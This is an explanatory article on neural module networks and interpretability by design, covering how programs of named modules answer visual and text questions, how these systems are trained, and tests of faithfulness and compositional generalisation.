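# Making neural networks compute in steps a person can follow: modules, programs and tests of compositional generalisation

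## What it means for a network to compute in readable steps

A neural network is a mathematical function with a large number of adjustable values, called weights. Training means running the network on examples and changing the weights a little at a time until the outputs are close to the right ones. Nobody writes down the method the trained network uses to get from input to output, and usually nobody knows it. Since the mid-2010s, some researchers have built networks that produce an answer through a sequence of named operations, such as finding the dogs in a picture and then counting them. A person can read the sequence and check each step. Much of this work deals with questions about images, where a person can check a step by looking at the image.

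Take the question "Is there a red shape above a circle?", put to a picture of coloured shapes. A monolithic network, one with no separate named parts, turns the picture and the question into lists of numbers, merges the lists and computes a probability for each possible answer. If the answer is "yes", someone who wants to know why has only the numbers in between to go on. Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Compositional Question Answering with Neural Module Networks*, built a network that splits the question into five jobs:

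1. Find the red shapes.
2. Find the circles.
3. Shift the region from step 2 upward, so that it covers the area above the circles.
4. Keep only the places that appear in both step 1 and step 3.
5. Check whether anything remains, and answer "yes" if it does.

Steps 1 to 4 each produce a heatmap over the picture. If the final answer is wrong, a person can look at the heatmaps and perhaps see that step 1 highlighted an orange square.

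The model assembles a network for each question from a shared set of parts, so different questions get networks with different structures. The same part finds the dog for both "Where is the dog?" and "What color is the dog?" Andreas and colleagues argued for this design on the grounds that questions differ in how many steps they require. "Is this a truck?" needs one piece of information from the image, while "How many objects are to the left of the toaster?" needs several steps, and there is no upper limit on how many a question can require.

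### Modules, programs and what training leaves open

Each of the five parts is a *module*: a small network or function with a named job, which can combine with others. A *program* is the arrangement of modules that answers one input. Many papers call it a layout. The program for the red shape and the circle is

`measure[is](combine[and](attend[red], re-attend[above](attend[circle])))`

and one reads it from the inside out. Later systems often use plainer names. Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020), in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, turn the sentence "All the dogs are black" into

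`equal(count(find[dogs]), count(filter[black](find[dogs])))`

which amounts to counting the dogs, counting the black dogs and comparing the two numbers. A parser produces the program from the sentence. The *executor* then runs the program on the image or text and returns the answer. Whatever one step passes to the next is an *intermediate output*. In this system the intermediate output of `find[dogs]` is a list of probabilities, one for each box that an object detector has drawn on the picture. Ideally the boxes around dogs get values near 1 and all the others get values near 0.

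Researchers can train the modules by labelling every step of every training example, which could mean having people draw boxes around dogs in thousands of pictures. They more often use *end-task supervision*, in which the training data contain the question, the picture and the right final answer, but no labels for the steps. Training then uses the error in the final answer to adjust all the modules at once. This saves labelling work but does not determine what each module does, because any division of the work that yields right answers scores equally well.

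Subramanian and colleagues show that a module's name can misdescribe what it does. Given a picture of two dogs, one of them not black, their basic network correctly judged "All the dogs are black" to be false, but `find[dogs]` had missed one of the dogs. The `find` module was doing both the finding and the filtering by colour. A person had chosen its name, and nothing in the training tied the module's behaviour to that name.

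An explanation is *faithful* if it describes how the system really reached its answer, and merely *plausible* if it looks right to a reader. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a broad review of open research problems, describes one general test, which is to intervene on the computation and see whether it changes as a person would expect from the explanation. Suppose every dog in a picture is black and someone repaints one of them white. If the program above is faithful, the output of `find[dogs]` stays the same, the output of `filter[black]` loses one box, and the answer changes to false. If the output of `find[dogs]` changes too, the program misdescribes the computation even though the answer is still right. Most early papers only inspected a few examples by eye, which is not enough to measure how often this happens.

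When a faithful program gives a wrong answer, its intermediate outputs point to the module at fault. Hu, Andreas and colleagues (2018) found in *Explainable Neural Computation via Stack Neural Module Networks* that people who watched their model's intermediate outputs could better predict when it would succeed or fail than people who worked with other leading models. An unfaithful program may be worse than none, because it sends the person debugging to the wrong place.

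### Two meanings of "human-like"

A network can be human-like in its behaviour, meaning that it gives the answers a person would give on new inputs, especially new combinations of familiar parts. It can also be human-like in its steps, meaning that it reaches its answers by a route a person would recognise. These properties are easy to confuse, but a system can have either one without the other.

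McCurdy, Soulos and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Compositional Behavior in Neural Models*, deliberately define compositional behaviour by what a model does, not by what happens inside it. If people see an input as built from parts, and a model handles those parts correctly, alone or in other combinations, then it should also handle the whole correctly. For example, a system that can get from X to Y and from Y to Z should be able to get from X to Z. Most of the researchers surveyed accepted this definition, but respondents disagreed about whether current behavioural tests are enough to establish that a model has the ability.

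A system can give the right meaning for every sentence without working it out from the words, as a person would. In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) imagine a language with exactly four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. If *a* means John, *b* means Mary and *R* means "saw", then aRb means "John saw Mary". A table that lists each sentence with its meaning always gives the right answer, and is probably the most efficient design for so small a language. But no part of the table stands for John, and no step combines John with seeing. If one row is deleted, the other three work exactly as before.

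New words can distinguish a system that looks up memorised answers from one that combines parts by a rule. *From Frege to ChatGPT* (Russin, Williams and colleagues, 2024) recounts a version of this test from the philosopher Gareth Evans. His toy language has ten names and ten predicates, which make a hundred sentences. One speaker might have memorised a hundred separate meanings, while another might know the twenty words and a rule for joining them. Both understand all hundred sentences, so nobody can tell them apart by testing those. But if both learn Fz, a sentence with a new name, only the speaker with the rule will also understand Gz and Hz. Tests of compositional generalisation work in much the same way, measuring success on new combinations of parts that each appeared in training.

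Passing such a test rules out a plain table, but it doesn't show that a person would recognise the steps, because many different methods can give correct answers on new inputs. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, cite a small network that learned modular addition, the kind of sum used for hours on a clock. A person would add the numbers and wrap around at the end. The network had learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which represent numbers as combinations of waves, and researchers worked this out only afterwards.

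A system can also compute in readable steps without behaving as a person would. Goodale and Mascarenhas point out that one can write a system of explicit symbols and rules in which "Ann" may only ever come first. It would build "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" from recognisable parts, with every step legible, but could not represent "Bill introduced Claire to Ann". No human speaker behaves like that. A less contrived case is a module network that follows the same program a person would but gives wrong answers when the circles are small, because its circle-finding module misses them.

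### The argument from systematicity

The question of whether networks combine parts as people do is older than module networks. Its best-known statement is Fodor and Pylyshyn's *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). They argued against connectionism, the view that the mind is fundamentally a network of simple units joined by weighted connections, and defended the classical view that thinking consists of operations on structured symbols. They observe that anyone who knows how to say in English that John loves the girl also knows how to say that the girl loves John, and they call this property *systematicity*. It would be hard to explain if people learned a language by memorising a phrase book, since one can learn any page of a phrase book without the rest, but it is expected if sentences consist of parts that can trade places. Fodor and Pylyshyn argue that thought is systematic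 too, since whoever can think that John loves the girl can think that the girl loves John, so the two mental representations must share their parts. Classical systems have such parts by design, but a network might use one unit for "John as lover" and an unrelated one for "John as loved", and then the ability to represent one thought would give no reason to expect the other. They conclude that the mind is not a connectionist network at the level of thought, although a network might be the hardware on which a symbolic system runs.

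The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky replied that a network can have parts of its own kind. *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (Smolensky, 1990) gives the full construction, which describes a structure as a set of *roles*, each with a *filler*. In the string "aba", the roles are the three positions and the fillers are the letters in them. Each filler and each role has its own vector, which is a list of numbers. To bind a filler to a role, one multiplies each number in the filler's vector by each number in the role's. A filler of three numbers and a role of two give a grid of six products, called the tensor product. The sum of the grids for all the bindings represents the whole structure. "John loves Mary" becomes John ⊗ lover + Mary ⊗ loved, and "Mary loves John" becomes Mary ⊗ lover + John ⊗ loved. These totals differ even though they use the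 same four vectors, whereas adding the vectors for the words would give the same total for both sentences. As long as the structure does not exceed the network's capacity, a simple operation recovers each filler exactly. Smolensky wanted the structure to be present in the numbers while many units worked on it in parallel. He did not want networks that merely imitate symbolic programs, because he expected them to be just as brittle.

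Fodor and Pylyshyn objected that nothing about networks in general explains why minds always behave systematically, though they never denied that a network could be made to do so. Smolensky accepted that it takes real ingenuity to get from a network what symbol systems provide automatically. In 2026 researchers still disputed whether trained networks had met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. Smolensky's answer is awkward for interpretability because a representation can have parts without those parts being readable. In a tensor product representation, every unit may contribute to every constituent at once, so a person who looks at the units without knowing the role vectors will not see John, even though he is represented there.

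### Building structure in, or looking for it afterwards

Most current interpretability research takes a network trained purely for performance and tries to work out what it does. Sharkey and colleagues break this reverse engineering into three stages: divide the network into components, describe what each component does, and check the descriptions. The first stage is already difficult because the obvious components, single neurons, tend to respond to several unrelated things. Attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between words, have the same problem, and whole layers are too coarse.

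When Sharkey and colleagues wrote, the leading alternative was sparse dictionary learning, which trains a second, smaller network to re-express the first one's activity using a large dictionary of patterns, only a few of which are active at a time. The translation loses so much that when researchers substituted a dictionary of 16 million patterns for part of the internal activity of OpenAI's GPT-4, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. Other after-the-fact methods also have a poor record. *Foundational Challenges* notes that several popular techniques for scoring which inputs mattered to a decision were introduced with convincing case studies but later did no better than random baselines on basic tests.

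This is why some interpretability researchers would like networks that are "pre-carved", in Sharkey and colleagues' phrase, meaning divided into parts from the start. Interpretability by design is an old idea, and small decision trees are an early example. Module networks apply it to harder problems. The designer divides the network into components and begins to describe them by giving each a name, which is a first guess at what it does. These guesses still have to be checked, as the `find[dogs]` module that missed a dog shows, but checking is much easier when there is a specific claim to test at a known place in the network.

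The drawback is that the designer's divisions may be wrong for the task, since a good solution need not use human concepts. *Foundational Challenges* describes work on AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, in which researchers isolated chess concepts that do not occur in human games and taught them to expert players. The experts could understand the new concepts but struggled to learn those that clashed with accepted ideas of good play. A chess network restricted to operations that people had already named might have been easier to read but worse at chess. Performance has also been a problem more generally. Sharkey and colleagues report that many attempts to train directly for interpretable internal activity have produced uncompetitive networks, and that the tangled representations returned anyway.

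The survey *Vision-Language Pre-training* (2022) found that most recent methods for working with images and text used large monolithic transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. It also found that research on module networks had become less popular, but held that compositional generalisation still deserved study.

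## Choosing the operations and how they connect

The designer of a module network has to decide before training which operations exist, what each takes as input and what each returns. This is hard when the network must answer questions about images. In older vision tasks, such as detecting objects, the question is fixed and only the image changes. Wu, Teney and colleagues (2016) point out in *Visual Question Answering* that when people can ask anything, neither the form of the question nor the operations it requires are known in advance. The designer therefore needs a set of operations small enough to train but broad enough to handle new questions.

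### The five original module types

Andreas and colleagues let three types of data pass between modules. An *image* is a grid of features that a standard vision network extracts from the picture. An *attention* is a grid with one number in each cell, high where the picture matters for the current step, which a person can inspect as a heatmap. A *label* is a probability for each possible answer. Two modules can connect only if one returns the type that the other takes.

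| Module | Takes | Returns | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| `attend[c]` | image | attention | Multiplies the features at each position by a set of weights and adds up the results |
| `re-attend[c]` | attention | attention | Passes the whole grid through two fully connected layers, the first with 32 units |
| `combine[c]` | two attentions | attention | Merges the grids with a convolution and a nonlinear function |
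| `classify[c]` | image, attention | label | Averages the image features, weighted by the attention, and passes the average through one layer |
| `measure[c]` | attention | label | Goes from the grid straight to an answer, without the image |

For `combine` and `classify`, the table follows *Survey of Recent Advances in Visual Question Answering* (2017) and Feng's course slides, *Neural Module Networks*, which describe the version published in 2016. That version also renamed `attend` to `find` and `classify` to `describe`, and most later papers use the newer names.

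The *c* in brackets stands for a word. `attend[red]` and `attend[circle]` are two *instances* of one type, meaning they do the same kind of computation with different weights.

`measure` doesn't need the image because the numbers in an attention don't have to add up to a fixed total. If a picture has no circles, every cell in the attention grid can be close to zero, and `measure` can answer "no" from that blank grid alone. Answering a question about colour also requires the image, so it needs `classify`.

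The question's grammar determines how the modules connect. A standard parser and some hand-written rules reduce "Is there a circle next to a square?" to `is(circle, next-to(square))`. Each innermost word becomes an `attend` module, and the outermost word becomes `measure` for yes/no questions and `classify` for all others. Anything in between becomes `re-attend` if it has one input and `combine` if it has two.

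### One question on a grid of nine cells

Suppose a picture has three rows and three columns, with a red square at the top centre, a blue circle directly below it and a red triangle at the bottom left. The question is "Is there a red shape above a circle?" All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Step | Top row | Middle row | Bottom row |
|---|---|---|---|
| `attend[red]` | 0.1, 0.8, 0.0 | 0.0, 0.1, 0.0 | 0.9, 0.0, 0.1 |
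| `attend[circle]` | 0.0, 0.1, 0.0 | 0.1, 0.9, 0.0 | 0.1, 0.0, 0.0 |
| `re-attend[above]` | 0.1, 0.9, 0.0 | 0.1, 0.0, 0.0 | 0.0, 0.0, 0.0 |
| `combine[and]` | 0.1, 0.8, 0.0 | 0.0, 0.0, 0.0 | 0.0, 0.0, 0.0 |

If the top centre cell has features of 0.8 for redness and 0.1 for roundness, `attend[red]` with weights 1 and 0 returns 0.8, and `attend[circle]` with weights 0 and 1 returns 0.1. Real features have no such labels, and there are hundreds of them. `re-attend[above]` moves every row of the circle grid up by one. `combine[and]` then keeps the smaller of the two numbers in each cell. The triangle is the reddest thing in the picture, but this step replaces its 0.9 with a low number because there is no circle below it. `measure[is]` receives a grid with one high value and returns, say, 0.95 for "yes" and 0.05 for "no".

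Here the modules do exactly what their names suggest, but training only on final answers does not guarantee this. Before training, `combine[and]` is no closer to computing an overlap than a union or a difference. It can learn to compute the overlap only because the same weights have to work in every question that uses the module. In the examples Andreas and colleagues inspected, the colour detectors and the shifts behaved as expected.

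### How finely to divide the work

Andreas and colleagues tested their system on two datasets that place very different demands on its operations. SHAPES, which they built, has 244 yes/no questions about coloured shapes on a 3-by-3 grid, paired with 15,616 images. VQA has more than 200,000 photographs, each with three questions written by people.

| | Module instances | Distinct layouts | Most modules in one layout |
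|---|---|---|---|
| SHAPES | 8 | 164 | 6 |
| VQA | 1,995 | 66,549 | 4 |

SHAPES has a tiny vocabulary and fairly deep programs, while the VQA photographs need a huge vocabulary but only shallow programs, since most questions involve only one or two pieces of information. The SHAPES programs have no `classify` and the VQA programs have no `re-attend`, so neither dataset used all five types.

With 1,995 instances, the choice of grain starts to matter. `attend[llama]` has its own weights, which only questions about llamas can train, and it gains nothing from what `attend[sheep]` has learned. Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Compose Neural Networks for Question Answering*, replaced all these instances with a single `find` module that receives the word as an input:

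find[i] = softmax(a ⊙ σ(Bvⁱ ⊕ CW ⊕ d))

Here *W* holds the image features at every position, and *vⁱ* is a vector for word *i*. The weights *a*, *B*, *C* and *d* are the same for all words. The module adds the transformed word vector to the transformed features at each position (⊕), sets negative values to zero (σ), multiplies by *a* (⊙) to get a score, and turns the scores into proportions that add up to 1 (softmax). The word vectors still have to be learned one by one, but the module will treat "state" and "province" alike if training brings their vectors close together. Because the proportions must add up to 1, the grid can no longer be blank. If nothing in the picture matches, the module can at best spread its attention thinly.

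The 2016 system also replaced `re-attend` with `relate`. `re-attend` works only on images because it maps one grid of fixed size to another, whereas `relate` uses the features of whatever the previous step picked out. This let the same kinds of modules answer questions about a geographical database, where "What cities are in Georgia?" becomes `and(find[city], relate[in](lookup[Georgia]))`.

Hu, Andreas and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to Reason*, went further and gave each module a weighted mixture of all the words in the question. They compared this design with the original one, training both on the same *expert layouts*, which are correct programs supplied with the training questions. Accuracy rose from 90.8% to 100% on SHAPES and from 72.1% to 78.9% on CLEVR, a larger synthetic dataset. Hu and colleagues attribute the gains to how their modules receive words, but they had also replaced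 the learned `combine` with fixed operations that take the smaller or larger of two values, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of grain. The new design did worse on questions that compare the colours of two objects, scoring 52.5%, barely above chance, against 74.4% for separate modules. Further training, in which the programs could depart from the expert layouts, raised the new design's score on these questions to 82.8%.

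Sharing also makes a module harder to interpret. The name `attend[red]` at least shows which word the module is responsible for. To know what a shared `find` is looking for, a person has to check which words it weighted, and these may not be the expected ones. In one of Hu and colleagues' examples, a `find` module that should have located a red metallic thing also gave weight to the word "right" from elsewhere in the question. They suggest that it searched mainly in the left half of the picture because a later step would look to the right of whatever it found. This may well improve accuracy, but it means that `find` is doing part of another module's job.

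*A Survey on Interpretable Cross-modal Reasoning* (Xue, Qian and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes between systems with specialised modules, systems in which one "meta" module performs every function, and hybrids that mix modules with ordinary code. With a single meta module, the program still lists named steps, but the same weights carry out all of them.

### Accuracy, and the network beside the modules

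On SHAPES, the original system answered 90.6% of questions correctly. Always giving the more common answer scores 63.0%, and a monolithic network that read the question and the image scored 65.3%. Slides by Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues, also titled *Neural Module Networks*, report 76.5% for a network with attention but no modules. In another test, Andreas and colleagues removed from the training data all questions that need six modules. The system still got 89.7% of such questions right, compared with 85.2% when it had trained on them. The improvement may be noise, given how few distinct questions there are, but the system clearly handled longer programs than it had seen in training.

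The results on photographs are harder to interpret, because the modules did not work alone. Andreas and colleagues also fed the question to a recurrent network, which reads a sentence word by word and never sees the picture. They gave two reasons. Their parser reduces "What is flying?" and "What are flying?" to the same program, although the answers should be "kite" and "kites". And if the picture is unclear, "brown" is a sensible guess for the colour of a bear. These are the percentages correct on VQA's development test:

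| System | Yes/no | Number | Other | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network, question only | 78.2 | 35.7 | 26.6 | 48.8 |
| Monolithic network, question and image | 78.9 | 35.2 | 36.4 | 53.7 |
| Modules only | 69.4 | 30.7 | 22.7 | 42.7 |
| Modules and recurrent network | 77.7 | 37.2 | 39.3 | 54.8 |

The modules alone did worse than a network with no access to the image. The full system was the best of the four, and it did far better than either part alone on "other" questions, such as those about objects and their attributes, so the modules contributed something. But the heatmaps show only part of how the system reached its answer.

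In the 2015 system, each half produced a probability for every answer, and the final answer came from a weighted geometric average of the two. A person could at least compare what each half favoured. The conference version, *Neural Module Networks* (Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2016), joined the halves earlier. According to Feng, it added the recurrent network's output to the last module's output, then passed the sum through another layer to get an answer. *Learning to Compose* does much the same, which Andreas and colleagues say lets the question "influence the answer directly". Accuracy on the main test rose from 58.7% with the original design to 59.4% with the new one. But the last module now outputs a list of numbers that has a meaning only after the other network's numbers have been added, so a person can no longer read an answer from that module alone.

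### CLEVR's program language

Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues (2016), in *CLEVR*, fixed a list of operations first and generated the questions from it, so every question has a correct program. The dataset has 100,000 computer-generated images, each showing three to ten objects, and nearly a million questions, 853,554 of them unique. Each object is a cube, sphere or cylinder in one of two sizes, two materials and eight colours, and can be left of, right of, behind or in front of another.

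The program language has 26 functions. Some of them filter a set of objects by an attribute, and others look up an attribute, count a set, find the objects in a given direction, or compare two values. "What color is the cube behind the cylinder?" becomes

`query_color(unique(filter_shape(cube, relate(behind, unique(filter_shape(cylinder, scene()))))))`

The program runs from the inside out, starting with `scene`, which returns all the objects. `filter_shape` keeps the cylinders, and `unique` checks that there is exactly one, rejecting the question as badly posed if there isn't. `relate` returns everything behind the cylinder, the next two functions pick out the one cube among those objects, and `query_color` returns its colour. This program is a chain, but other questions need a tree. In an example from *DDRprog* (2018), the program for "How many objects are red or spheres?" filters for red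 things and for spheres on separate branches, then merges the two sets and counts the result.

These functions run on a *scene graph*, an exact list of the objects and their positions, rather than on pixels. They define what each step should return if vision were perfect, and a module network still has to learn to do the same from the picture. The functions and modules also don't correspond one to one. In CLEVR's language, one function can look up the size of a cube, another the size of a sphere, and a third can compare them. Hu and colleagues' modules accept only attentions as inputs, so none of them can receive a size from another. Hu and colleagues converted the CLEVR programs with hand-written rules, and in the converted programs a single `compare` module has to look up both sizes and compare them. A person reading such a program can see where the network attended but not which sizes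 it found.

Johnson and colleagues had a correct program for every question, so they could measure how many steps each question requires. They cut each program down to the smallest one that gave the same answer for the picture at hand. Suppose a picture contains one cylinder and two brown cubes. "What color is the cube behind the cylinder?" then has the same answer as "What color is the cube?", so a network can ignore the cylinder and still be right. On questions about attributes, the networks they tested, all monolithic or simpler, did no worse as the full programs got longer, but did worse as the shortened programs got longer. A right answer to a long question is therefore weak evidence that every operation in its program worked.

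*DDRprog* notes that new architectures soon solved CLEVR, with and without the programs. Johnson and colleagues had warned that a high score was not the goal, since a system hand-built for CLEVR's small world might do well there and nowhere else.

### Operations for text

Gupta, Lin and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Module Networks for Reasoning over Text*, wrote a list of operations for DROP, a dataset of questions about paragraphs that often require counting, sorting or arithmetic. Attention here covers words instead of places in a picture. "Who kicked the longest field goal in the second quarter?" becomes `relocate(find-max-num(filter(find())))`, which runs as follows:

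1. `find` puts attention on the mentions of field goals in the paragraph.
2. `filter` keeps those in the second quarter.
3. `find-max-num` works out which number goes with each and keeps the field goal with the largest.
4. `relocate` moves the attention from that field goal to the person who kicked it.

There are more data types than in the original image system, including numbers, dates, counts and differences between dates. The types rule out many bad programs in advance, because a module that takes a number cannot follow one that returns a date.

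Some of these modules have little or nothing of their own to learn. `compare-num-lt`, which picks the item with the smaller number, first calls `find-num` on each item to get a probability for each number in the paragraph. It then computes

p(N₁ < N₂) = Σᵢ Σⱼ 1[nᵢ < nⱼ] N₁(i) N₂(j)

which adds up the probabilities of all the pairs in which the first number is smaller. Suppose, with invented figures, that `find-num` gives city A a population of 3 million with probability 0.8 and 9 million with probability 0.2, and gives city B 5 million with certainty. The module then puts 0.8 of its attention on city A and 0.2 on city B. If the result is wrong, the fault lies in the numbers that `find-num` supplied, because the comparison itself is plain arithmetic. Counting was much less reliable. Gupta and colleagues' `count` module has to learn how many separate stretches of text an attention covers, and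 they found its training unstable. On questions that compare numbers, their system scored 92.7 against 85.1 for MTMSN, a leading black-box model, but on counting questions it scored 55.7 against 61.6. (These are F1 scores, which give partial credit for partly correct answers, out of 100.)

Designers can also choose operations by looking at how people break questions into steps. For *Break It Down* (2020), trained crowd workers split questions from ten existing datasets into simpler steps. The resulting dataset, Break, has more than 83,000 of these decompositions, for questions about images, text and databases. It shows what steps people consider natural across many kinds of questions, which a designer's own list may not. A decomposition only lists the steps, so someone still has to build modules that can carry them out.

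### When no operation fits

Real questions often require operations that the designers did not include. Gupta and colleagues trained and tested their model on only about a quarter of DROP, choosing questions by their opening words so that the modules would cover them. The model scored 77.4 on that part, slightly ahead of MTMSN's 76.5. On the complete validation data it scored 65.4 against MTMSN's 72.8, even with an added module for addition and subtraction. Most of the mistakes came from missing operations. "Which racial groups are smaller than 2%?" needs a filter that compares numbers. "Which quarterback threw the most touchdown passes?" needs a separate count for each player, and Gupta and colleagues did not see how to design a readable module for that.

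Questions that don't fit also harm the model's answers to other questions. The parser has to produce a program for every question, and training then adjusts the modules in that program towards the right answer, regardless of what each module is meant to do. A `find` module used for enough questions that don't fit gets worse at finding. This is why Gupta and colleagues left such questions out of training.

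In the original image system, gaps in the list were harder to notice. Any word could have its own `attend` instance, so the parser could nearly always build a program. It built `be(people, likely)` from "Are these people most likely experiencing a work day?", when the sensible program would have been `is(people, work)`. The network still runs such a program and returns an answer.

Adding operations helps when it is clear which ones are missing. *Teaching Neural Module Networks to Do Arithmetic* (2022) extended the DROP modules to add and subtract two or three numbers and gave the modules that handle numbers more information from the question. The score rose by 17.7 points on a set of questions that included arithmetic. But a person has to recognise each missing operation and design a module for it, and this result comes from only one dataset.

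The alternative is a catch-all module that goes straight from the text to an answer. Gupta and colleagues decided against one because the text encoder that feeds all the modules would then learn to do the reasoning itself, where a reader cannot see it, even for questions that the named modules could handle. Subramanian and colleagues added one, `extract-answer`, to a similar system and later measured its effect on faithfulness. The module solves the coverage problem, since every question then has a program that could in principle answer it. But end-task supervision does not favour a program of four readable steps over a program with one opaque step.

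## Predicting the program and training the modules

To answer a question, a system must choose the right modules and connect them in the right order. In the first module networks, a grammatical parser with hand-written rules did this, and it stayed fixed throughout training. Andreas and colleagues checked the first 50 parses in the VQA training set by hand. The parser handled 80–90% of questions about simple properties correctly, but its parses of more complicated questions often included irrelevant words.

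This approach failed on CLEVR's long questions. Johnson, Hariharan and colleagues (2017), in *Inferring and Executing Programs for Visual Reasoning*, ran the 2016 parsing code on a random sample of them. From "Are there more small blue spheres than tiny green things?" it extracted only "is blue", "is sphere" and the two combined, which cannot be arranged to compare two counts. For several other questions the parser failed and returned a default fragment, `_what _thing`, that contains nothing from the question.

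A fixed parser also can't improve, because training adjusts only the modules. Andreas and colleagues suggested learning the programs and modules together, which turned out to be hard.

### Why each problem obstructs the other

Suppose the question is "How many things are right of the blue cube?" and the correct program is `count(relocate(find()))`. At the start of training, all three modules have random weights. Even if the system tries the correct program, the answer will probably be wrong, so the system has no evidence that this program is better than the others. The modules, in turn, learn from whatever programs the system tries, and a module that has to find things in one question and count them in the next cannot learn either job well. Vani, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) point out in *Iterated learning for emergent systematicity in VQA* that modules are unlikely to specialise unless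 the programs use them consistently.

Choosing a program also poses a mathematical problem. Neural networks learn by backpropagation, which works out how a tiny change in each weight would change the error. But a tiny change in the weights that determine the program usually leaves the same program in place, so the error stays the same and backpropagation gives no information about how to improve the choice. Researchers got around this either with reinforcement learning, which tries out programs and makes the successful ones more likely, or by replacing the all-or-nothing choice of program with a gradual one.

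In *Learning to Compose*, Andreas and colleagues had the parser propose a handful of programs for each question instead of one, and used reinforcement learning to choose among them. A small network scored the candidates, and the system picked one at random, favouring high scores, and ran it. The higher the probability that the program gave to the right answer, the more training raised its score. On a small set of geography questions, accuracy rose from 51.7% with fixed programs to 54.3%, and from 35.7% to 42.9% on a version that added yes/no questions. But the network could not choose the right program if the parser did not propose it.

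### Copying expert layouts, then exploring

In *Learning to Reason*, Hu and colleagues let the system choose from all possible layouts. In their End-to-End Module Network (N2NMN), a recurrent network reads the question and writes the program one module at a time. It writes each module after its inputs, so `describe(relocate(find()))` becomes the sequence `find`, `relocate`, `describe`. The probability of a layout is the product of the probabilities of its modules. If these are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, the layout's probability is about 0.68.

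Training minimises the expected error over the layouts that the network might write:

L(θ) = E[ L̃(θ, l; q, I) ], with l drawn from p(l | q; θ)

Here θ stands for all the weights in the system, q is the question, I is the image and l is a layout. L̃ is the error in the answer when the system uses that layout. Hu and colleagues estimate the gradient, the direction in which the weights should change, from one sampled layout at a time:

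∇L ≈ (L̃ − b) ∇log p(l | q; θ) + ∇L̃

The second term trains the modules by ordinary backpropagation through the assembled network. The first term, the *policy gradient*, trains the choice of layout. The baseline *b* is a running average of recent errors. Suppose *b* is 0.7 and the sampled layout produces an error of 0.2. The difference is −0.5, and because training moves against the gradient, this layout becomes more probable. An error of 1.5 would make it less probable. This signal is crude because it is a single number for the whole layout and does not show which module was the wrong choice.

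To give the search a better start, Hu and colleagues first trained the network to copy expert layouts. The modules learned to answer questions at the same time, always inside the expert's layout, so each module's function was consistent from the beginning. The second stage trained the network with the policy gradient, without the expert layouts, and raised accuracy on CLEVR from 78.9% to 83.7%. In one example, the network added a `filter` module that removed attention from an empty part of the picture, which corrected the answer.

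Without expert layouts, the same system reached only 69.0%. It scored 74% to 88% on questions about one attribute of one object, but 49% to 54% on questions about whether two objects share an attribute, which is no better than guessing. With both stages, it scored 83% to 93% on those comparisons. The search from scratch seems never to have found programs that could make them, though it reached 96.2% on the much smaller SHAPES dataset.

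### How many expert programs a system needs

N2NMN copied an expert layout for every training question. Johnson and colleagues tested how far they could reduce that number. Their system has a *program generator*, which is a recurrent network much like N2NMN's, and an *execution engine*, their name for the executor. All the modules share one generic design. Each takes one or two blocks of image features and returns a block of the same shape, so any module can follow any other and every program runs. Training has three stages:

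1. The program generator learns from a small set of questions with expert programs.
2. The generator stays fixed while the modules learn from all the questions, using the programs that it writes.
3. Both train together by reinforcement learning, with a reward that depends only on whether the answer is right.

| Expert programs used | Accuracy on CLEVR |
|---|---|
| 9,000 | 88.6% |
| 18,000 | 95.4% |
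| 700,000 (all) | 96.9% |

CLEVR contains about 450,000 distinct programs, so a set of 18,000 covers at most 4% of them. The generator must have learned how the programs are built, because it could not have memorised them.

The expert programs also have to be varied enough. When Johnson and colleagues trained the system only on questions with short programs, it scored 55.3% on questions with long programs, while a monolithic network trained on the same questions scored 64.3%. The generator tended to write programs that referred to the right objects but stopped too early. They then kept the modules fixed and trained the generator on both kinds of question by reinforcement learning, without any more expert programs, which raised accuracy on questions with long programs to 77.8%.

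The same method helped with questions that people had written about CLEVR images, where further training of the generator alone raised accuracy from 54.0% to 66.6%. The generator learned, for instance, to use an existing module for the new word "box". In both cases, answers alone were enough to improve the programs because the modules already worked, which avoided the deadlock that arises when neither the generator nor the modules work yet.

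Vani and colleagues later needed only 100 expert programs to reach an accuracy on CLEVR comparable to that of Johnson and colleagues' system, which used 18,000. They drew on a theory from cognitive science that languages become more regular as each generation learns them from limited examples. Their method periodically starts a new program generator and trains it briefly on programs from the old one. This brief training tends to pass on regular patterns, which are easy to learn, and lose irregular ones. New modules then learn from the new generator's programs, and the generator and modules train together until the next generation. Vani and colleagues report that programs learned jointly with the modules do not become compositional without some added pressure of this kind.

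### Passing only attention between modules

The generic modules made Johnson and colleagues' system accurate but hard to interpret. Modules pass each other blocks of 128 grids of numbers, none of which has a fixed meaning. To see which parts of the image the network was using, Johnson and colleagues traced gradients back from the answer to the image features. Mascharka, Tran and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency by Design*, showed that this method is unreliable for the steps in the middle of a program. When they replaced a later module for identifying an object's colour with one for identifying its size, the picture of what an *earlier* module had attended to changed, even though the earlier module runs first and its output could not have changed.

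Their own system, called TbD, keeps Johnson and colleagues' program generator and list of operations but redesigns the modules. Every module that locates something must return a single grid, called an attention mask, with a value between 0 and 1 in each cell. The next module multiplies the image features by this mask before doing anything else, so it cannot ignore what it receives. The modules differ according to their jobs:

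- `Attention` narrows the mask to objects with a given property, such as being metal.
- `Relate` moves the mask in a given direction, and its design lets an object at one edge of the picture affect the result at the other.
- `Same` finds the other objects that share a property with the one in the mask.
- `And` and `Or` are fixed operations with no weights to learn, as in N2NMN.
- `Query` and `Compare` return blocks of features, from which a final classifier gets the answer.

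Many attention systems use a softmax, which gives a car a value of 1 if it is the only one in the picture but 0.5 if there are two. TbD avoids this by computing each cell's value independently, so both cars can have a value near 1.

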